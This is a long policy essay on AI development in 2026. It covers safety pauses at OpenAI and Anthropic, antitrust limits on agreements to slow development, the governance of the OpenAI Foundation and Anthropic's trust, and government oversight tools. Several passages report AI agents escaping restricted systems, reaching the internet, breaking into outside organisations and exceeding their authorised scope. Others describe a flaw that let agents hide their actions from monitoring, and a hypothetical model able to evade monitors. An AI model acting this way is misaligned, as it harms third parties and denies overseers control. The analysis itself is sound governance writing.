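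OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that the team never received the share of compute it had been promised. New products needed the same chips, and competition from rivals made those products more urgent. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. That conflict could have weakened the team even if OpenAI had no competitors.

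By August 2026 OpenAI was devoting a lot of compute to monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. It didn't say whether cost or speed explained the gap.

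Rapid development can also make research less useful after a company has paid for it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished. A regulator relying on such a study would have evidence about an older model than the current one. This can happen even if no one cuts a safety budget, and a company without competitors would have the same problem if it advanced just as fast.

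In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. In a later essay he wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. The signatories wanted government action, and competitive pressure was a large part of their case for it, but some of them are close enough to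 these safety decisions to know what limits the companies' choices.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons.

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

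This was a partial slowdown. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the new security measures had been very costly and had delayed its research. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it announced that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

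OpenAI's 2025 framework already required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it let some of Astra's training continue under its strictest controls. The rule, the attack and the damage to OpenAI's reputation could each have contributed to the decision to pause.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day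 pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

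Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

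Rivals showed little sign of slowing down in response to OpenAI's 11-day pause. During the pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Both models depended on earlier training, so their timing doesn't show whether either company had slowed its current work. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, but that was a decision about Meta's own product.

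These pauses show that competition doesn't always stop companies from slowing down. They are weaker evidence about the dangers that worry race theorists most. An AI agent that escapes can damage the developer's own systems, attack its business partners and expose it to lawsuits. A model that ignores its authorised limits is a bad product, so a company has selfish reasons to fix both faults.

The pauses were also short. If a new generation of models took six months, a two-week pause would use about 8% of that time. A company willing to lose two weeks might still refuse to stop for a year. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the largest sacrifice among these decisions, since OpenAI gave up a planned product, but customers would have noticed the model's fault too.

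### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that safety research was falling behind. He also cited the July attack as proof that existing safeguards weren't good enough. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, stresses that he wanted a slower pace rather than a moratorium. He proposed starting with outside evaluators embedded in each company, followed by coordination between companies and then between countries.

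Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed on the same day. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work. Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

Others saw an attempt to protect the leading companies. The French developer Mistral said some established companies were using the moment to consolidate their position (The Indian Express, *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*). The Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

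Chinese state media made a similar complaint about countries. Amodei's essay mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China was not fully global.

How much a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on its terms. Stopping every company at its current position would preserve the leaders' advantage, while a pause on only the most advanced models would fall mainly on the leaders and could let smaller developers catch up. Amodei may sincerely fear a disaster and also prefer terms that suit Anthropic. His motives matter less than who would set the limit, whom it would bind and who could check compliance.

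The essay is more useful as evidence about competition. Amodei and Hassabis had said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it, and the heads of two other leading developers then backed a slower pace. But agreeing in public was easy and committed them to little.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law treats one company's decision to slow down differently from an agreement between competitors to do so. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to pace AI development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

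A safety motive may not make such a deal legal under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a defendant couldn't justify restricting it by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could still argue that a narrow safety standard makes the market work better, for example by giving buyers information they lack. An agreement meant only to slow progress would be harder to defend.

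Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani reports that they accept that any company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

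The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed. Rivals can all praise an essay without agreeing to do anything, and the launches that followed make a secret slowdown harder to believe. But a private antitrust plaintiff who wins can recover three times their damages, so even a fairly weak lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about the next meeting.

The legal risk depends on what the companies do:

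| Action | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by itself | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Companies do safety research together | Rule of reason; registration can limit damages |
| Companies share test methods or reports of incidents | Often defensible if they don't share commercial plans |
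| Companies agree to delay models or cap their capabilities | High risk without a law that permits it |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Those that notify the authorities are liable for actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight regards the Act as only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

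Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies have since asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the companies are sincere in seeking more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. An agency could promise not to sue, but the companies would need a law to protect them from private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

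AI companies may not need an antitrust waiver for much of their safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for coordination than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Agreements to slow the release of new capabilities are a harder case. Lawyers were still arguing over them in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such agreements need special protection or fit within existing law.

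Antitrust law can help explain why companies haven't agreed on a common pace, but not why a company that thinks development is too fast doesn't slow down alone, since that is already legal. The subscribers' lawsuit would leave companies free to slow down individually, but the employees wrote in their letter that competition discourages this.

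## Can a company bind itself to put safety before profit?

A company can give its directors the legal right to put safety before profit and make it hard for investors to replace directors who do. It is much harder to stop the company's leaders from changing their minds, or to keep staff and suppliers from leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried harder than other frontier developers to bind themselves, and both have rewritten their rules as they raised more money.

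### Four legal forms

Directors of an ordinary company already have a lot of freedom to put safety first. A Delaware court will rarely overrule a board that delays a product for safety, as long as the board can argue that caution serves shareholders in the long run. Directors run into legal trouble when they openly put another aim above shareholders' returns. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down one of the defences that the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that the founders' wish to protect the site's community-minded culture didn't justify the defence.

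The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects alongside shareholders' financial interests, so they can turn down a profitable product or a higher takeover bid. But they don't have to, because the law lets them decide how to balance these interests. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model can sue over the harm, but not over the directors' neglect of the public purpose.

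A nonprofit has no owners. Its board must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A nonprofit that controls a company can appoint the company's directors and give investors a share of the profits but no vote. It can also cap the investors' share and keep whatever exceeds the cap.

A purpose trust holds property to advance an aim rather than to benefit particular people. It can elect a company's directors if it holds shares that carry the right to do so. Because it has no beneficiaries who could complain about the trustees, the trust agreement has to say who can take them to court.

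| Form | Who elects the company's directors | Who can sue over the mission | What directors may refuse investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company under a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Mainly the state attorney general | A say in how the company is run |
| Capped-profit company | The nonprofit parent | Mainly the state attorney general | Any return above the cap |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter creates special shares | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The most profitable course of action |
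| Company with a purpose trust | The trust, for the seats tied to its share | Whoever the trust agreement names | Depends on the company's own legal form |

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI's founders created it as a nonprofit in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges. Donors gave less than a fifth of that. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company, which it controlled, to take investors' money. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

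The cap determined who would get a windfall, but it did little to make the company careful. An investor whose investment had grown twentyfold would still receive every further dollar until it had grown a hundredfold, so they would have the usual reasons to want fast growth. Control over safety depended on the nonprofit's board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote on its board. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

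The employees had money at stake, since a planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had also given them almost no explanation. According to their letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That could have been true under the charter, but Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, so if the staff had moved there, the same work would have continued under an owner with no such mission.

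OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is a poor test of whether a board can put safety before profit. A law firm's review concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board also had no permanent successor ready and made no public case for its decision. A better-prepared board might have resisted the pressure to reinstate him for longer.

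### The 2025 recapitalisation

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors added pressure by setting deadlines. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

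OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

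The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. The conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions. Besides the power of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to appoint and remove the company's directors, these matter most for safety:

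- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new stock that votes on directors.
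- The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up any of its special voting rights.

The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". A decision to give more chips to a new product and fewer to monitoring could count as a safety decision or a budget decision, and directors may consider profit only if it is a budget decision.

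The recapitalisation also abolished the profit cap. In exchange, the Foundation received its 26% stake, plus rights to more if the share price rises enough. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. That is about 23% of the $852 billion investors had valued OpenAI at earlier in the year, so new investment has probably diluted the Foundation's share. Dilution doesn't weaken the Foundation's power over the board, which comes from a special class of stock. The Foundation can spend money from its stake sooner than it could have spent profits above the cap, but it would receive less than under the old arrangement if investors' returns went far beyond the cap.

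Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. After the attorneys general accepted the recapitalisation, his lawyer said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the court rejected his claims, according to Money.bg's *Голямото чакане продължава*. The new structure stayed in place, but the attorneys general can still go to court if OpenAI breaks its conditions, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

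### Has the Foundation stopped anything?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in an interview reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A little evidence has emerged since then. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

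This is the clearest public evidence that any of these structures has delayed a profitable product, but it is limited because the models, the reasons and the length of the delays are not public. Kolter also testified that the committee met no pushback. That may be because management respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee did before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors who would have to judge frontier models, and the containment of the agents built on them, mostly from information the company chose to give them.

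Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. In July OpenAI added to both boards David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. By September OpenAI had not yet named the second Foundation-only director, whom it had to appoint by late October.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

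Anthropic created its trust in 2023. The trust holds a single Class T share, which elects directors but pays no dividends and carries no general vote. The five trustees vote as a unit and choose their own successors, who serve one-year terms.

Until the stock-market listing in November 2026, the trust elected four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the trust lost its majority in practice by failing to fill a seat. One of the trust's directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break most ties.

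The listing changed how the trust fills a fourth board seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust now elects three directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to the appointment or removal. Dismissing Amodei would take four of the seven votes, so the trust's three directors would need the vote of a director whom the founders had accepted or elected.

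The trust's formal majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so that committee does not have to be independent. Anthropic could therefore give the founders a place on it, and appointed Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

The founders' votes come from one Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it and that a majority usually decides, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The trust would keep its right to elect directors, so it would become much stronger once the founders leave, but the founders may still be in charge when AGI arrives.

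The rules for changing or abolishing the trust are less clear. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the company and some groups of long-term shareholders could enforce its terms. In the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, loops found no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

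thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain matters through another special class of shares, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, the trust can protect the mission from outside investors more easily than from the people who run Anthropic. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions if the trust's share passed to someone else.

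The trust is not publicly known to have blocked any product or deal. Anthropic's executives, however, put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk in February 2026 by refusing Pentagon terms that would have allowed the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The trust may have made such decisions easier by choosing sympathetic directors, but these executives already wanted to refuse.

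### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind tried to secure independence after selling itself to Google in 2014. Its founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly modelled on nonprofits, because they didn't think a single corporation should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google was paying for the research, and DeepMind had no vote or veto to bargain with. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

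xAI shows how easily a company can drop a public purpose when one person controls it. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission, and the change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it in August 2025. Delaware has also made this fairly easy. Since 2020 its law has required only an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes to drop public benefit status, unless a company's charter asks for more.

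No public evidence shows that either arrangement stopped a company from doing something profitable. DeepMind never got the structure its founders wanted, and xAI kept its public benefit status for little more than a year.

### Can money and staff outvote a charter?

The case against charters is that a board has legal power only over the company, while much of the company's value depends on people and firms the board can't control. Researchers can resign, a supplier may own the computers, and investors can withhold the next round of funding. In 2023, OpenAI's directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and nearly all the employees then threatened to leave. Two years later, investors who had no power to abolish OpenAI's profit cap made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring, which removed the cap.

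Defenders of charters can accept all this and still think charters are useful. A charter lets careful directors choose a less profitable course without having to pretend it will pay off later. It also protects them from some of the people who want to replace them, and it may give a regulator something to enforce if the company tries to abandon its purpose.

OpenAI's restructuring supports the last point. The company dropped its plan to end nonprofit control after the attorneys general became involved, even though investors had been pressing for a simpler structure. So far, state officials enforcing charity law have done more to protect the mission than the nonprofit's own board is publicly known to have done, though they were less successful in protecting the cap on investors' returns.

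Anthropic has never been a charity, and no attorney general has comparable power over its purpose. If its directors balanced safety and profit poorly, shareholders would be the ones entitled to sue, and they might well have gained from the decision.

The evidence for charters is therefore strongest where directors already want to be careful, or where an outside official can enforce the terms. Neither helps much if outsiders can't see what the company is doing. Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement and giving OpenAI's safety committee its own technical staff would strengthen both structures at little expense. Employees could still leave, but a board that had good evidence and could explain it would have a better chance of persuading them to stay.

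### The effect of a stock-market listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public benefit duties. Any such discount was too small to keep the shares from selling above their initial price range.

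Investors may not expect the duties to cost them much. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned them in its filing that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. But by thezvi's reading of the same filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally and will slow development only if the whole industry does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

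Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so the more serious pressure may come from its bills. The company has promised to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company still has to pay its suppliers even if its charter excuses directors from maximising profit.

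Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the average cloud bill for two to three years, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training. It looks able to afford a pause of a few months, but might not be able to afford several years in which rivals took its customers.

Protecting founders from shareholders also has a drawback, because shareholders sometimes ask for more caution. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes, activists spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which gives them less personal reason to chase profit,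 but public shareholders couldn't overrule them if they became reckless.

OpenAI has more time to settle these questions. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). By 1 December it had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027. It had also lowered its private fundraising targets to no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

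A stock market listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control of OpenAI. The company would need the Foundation's written approval to weaken the Foundation's special stock, and would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. The safety committee's right to halt a release is less certain, because it rests on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that this right would remain in force after a listing.

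## Can governments control AGI developers without owning them?

Governments control many dangerous industries without owning them. Aviation authorities decide which aircraft may carry passengers, and drug regulators decide which medicines may be sold. Officials have already had some success doing this with AI. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control after talks with two attorneys general, who owned no part of the company.

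A regulator controls a developer in four steps: learning what the developer is building, checking that what the developer reports is true, setting conditions on the work, and stopping work that is too dangerous. The later steps usually depend on the earlier ones. A regulator that can ban models but can't test them will probably ban safe ones or allow dangerous ones.

By December 2026, American and European officials could learn a fair amount about models close to release. They were less able to check this information, and none of the main laws or agreements clearly let them stop a training run.

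### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU AI Act gives officials the widest powers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, even if training has not ended. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

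The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned $16.8 billion every quarter, as it did in the third, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

However, the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company that kept a very capable model in-house and used it to speed up its own research might have few obligations to the Commission. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with that kind of use.

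California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates some of what developers do internally. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But no official has to approve the framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

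New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without the ban, which was the closest either state came to a power to stop a release. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315, and states began to legislate on AI auditors in 2026.

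### The federal order and the Accord

Federal policy relies on developers' cooperation. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

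The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. It also defines the danger narrowly. A model that could help design a virus or deceive its overseers wouldn't be covered unless it was also skilled at hacking.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises four layers of control:

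- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

The first layer is unusual because it applies during training, when most of the other instruments have little effect. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the signatories don't promise to send them to the government.

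| Instrument | Learn | Check | Set conditions | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of large models; documents on demand | Tests by the Commission or its experts | The Commission can require developers to reduce serious risks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risks, whistleblowers | No required outside audit | Developers must follow the frameworks they wrote | No power |
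| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No required outside audit | Developers must follow the frameworks they wrote | No power |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Early access, if the developer offers it | Classified tests of hacking ability | By agreement with the developer | No power |
| White House Accord | Reports to the company's board | An external auditor who works with the company | The company's own controls | Only the company |

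### A training run that the staff think is unsafe

Suppose a California company plans to train a model using 10²⁷ operations, mainly to automate its own research. Some of its safety researchers expect the model to be able to evade the company's monitoring. Management disagrees and sets a date for training to start.

The government would most likely learn of a danger at an AGI developer from a whistleblower protected by California's SB 53. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for going to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Other employees, such as engineers on a product team, would have to rely on older, more general laws.

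Governments would probably learn less through the other instruments. If the company planned to sell the model in Europe, the Commission would learn that a very large model was coming, but not that the staff were worried. The company could choose to consult the NSA under the June order, but there would be no model to test before training began. Under the Accord, the board committee might hear about the dispute, but nobody would have to tell the government.

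Learning about the run wouldn't give California's attorney general a way to stop it. If the company's published framework promised better monitoring before such a run, starting without it would be a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion run. If the framework made no such promise, there might be no violation. Bad publicity would probably worry the company more than the fine.

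The company could therefore finish training. The Commission could then keep the model off the European market if it had evidence of a serious risk. The US government showed in June, in Anthropic's case, that it can also keep a model from the public. But blocking the release would do little about the danger in this case, which comes from a model operating inside the company. To address that, a government would need the power to suspend training or internal use, or it would have to use compulsory powers over production, which it normally keeps for emergencies.

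### How a voluntary system stopped a release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Fortune (2026) reported in August that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

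On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a licensing law, because a company that has watched a rival lose its product can't treat the next request as optional.

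The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its case rests largely on a public government action and OpenAI's own statements. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The episode shows that officials can take a model off the market within days, which many people doubt. But speed isn't enough, because a company needs to know what would make its model acceptable and a court needs a standard for reviewing a ban. The administration finished its voluntary review framework by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology, Fortune reported.

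Secrecy is a particular problem for smaller developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies left out of the government's briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) similarly argues that Congress can't easily turn the framework into law without access to it.

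A secret standard also makes favouritism easier to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back one company's model while a favoured rival launches. Neither is publicly known to have happened. But the Pentagon had been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, so the company had reason to wonder whether security was the only motive for the export controls.

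The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would allow interventions as fast as June's but make them harder to abuse.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A developer knows far more about its models than any official does, so regulators need someone to check its claims. The Accord assigns much of this checking to outside auditors. It does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The signatories will meet to agree on standards themselves.

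Financial auditing has a similar weakness, since companies pay the firms that examine their accounts. In the United States, though, those firms work to common standards, and a public oversight board inspects them. An AI auditor working under the Accord has neither safeguard yet. A developer could hire a sympathetic evaluator, give it a narrow question and truthfully report a good result.

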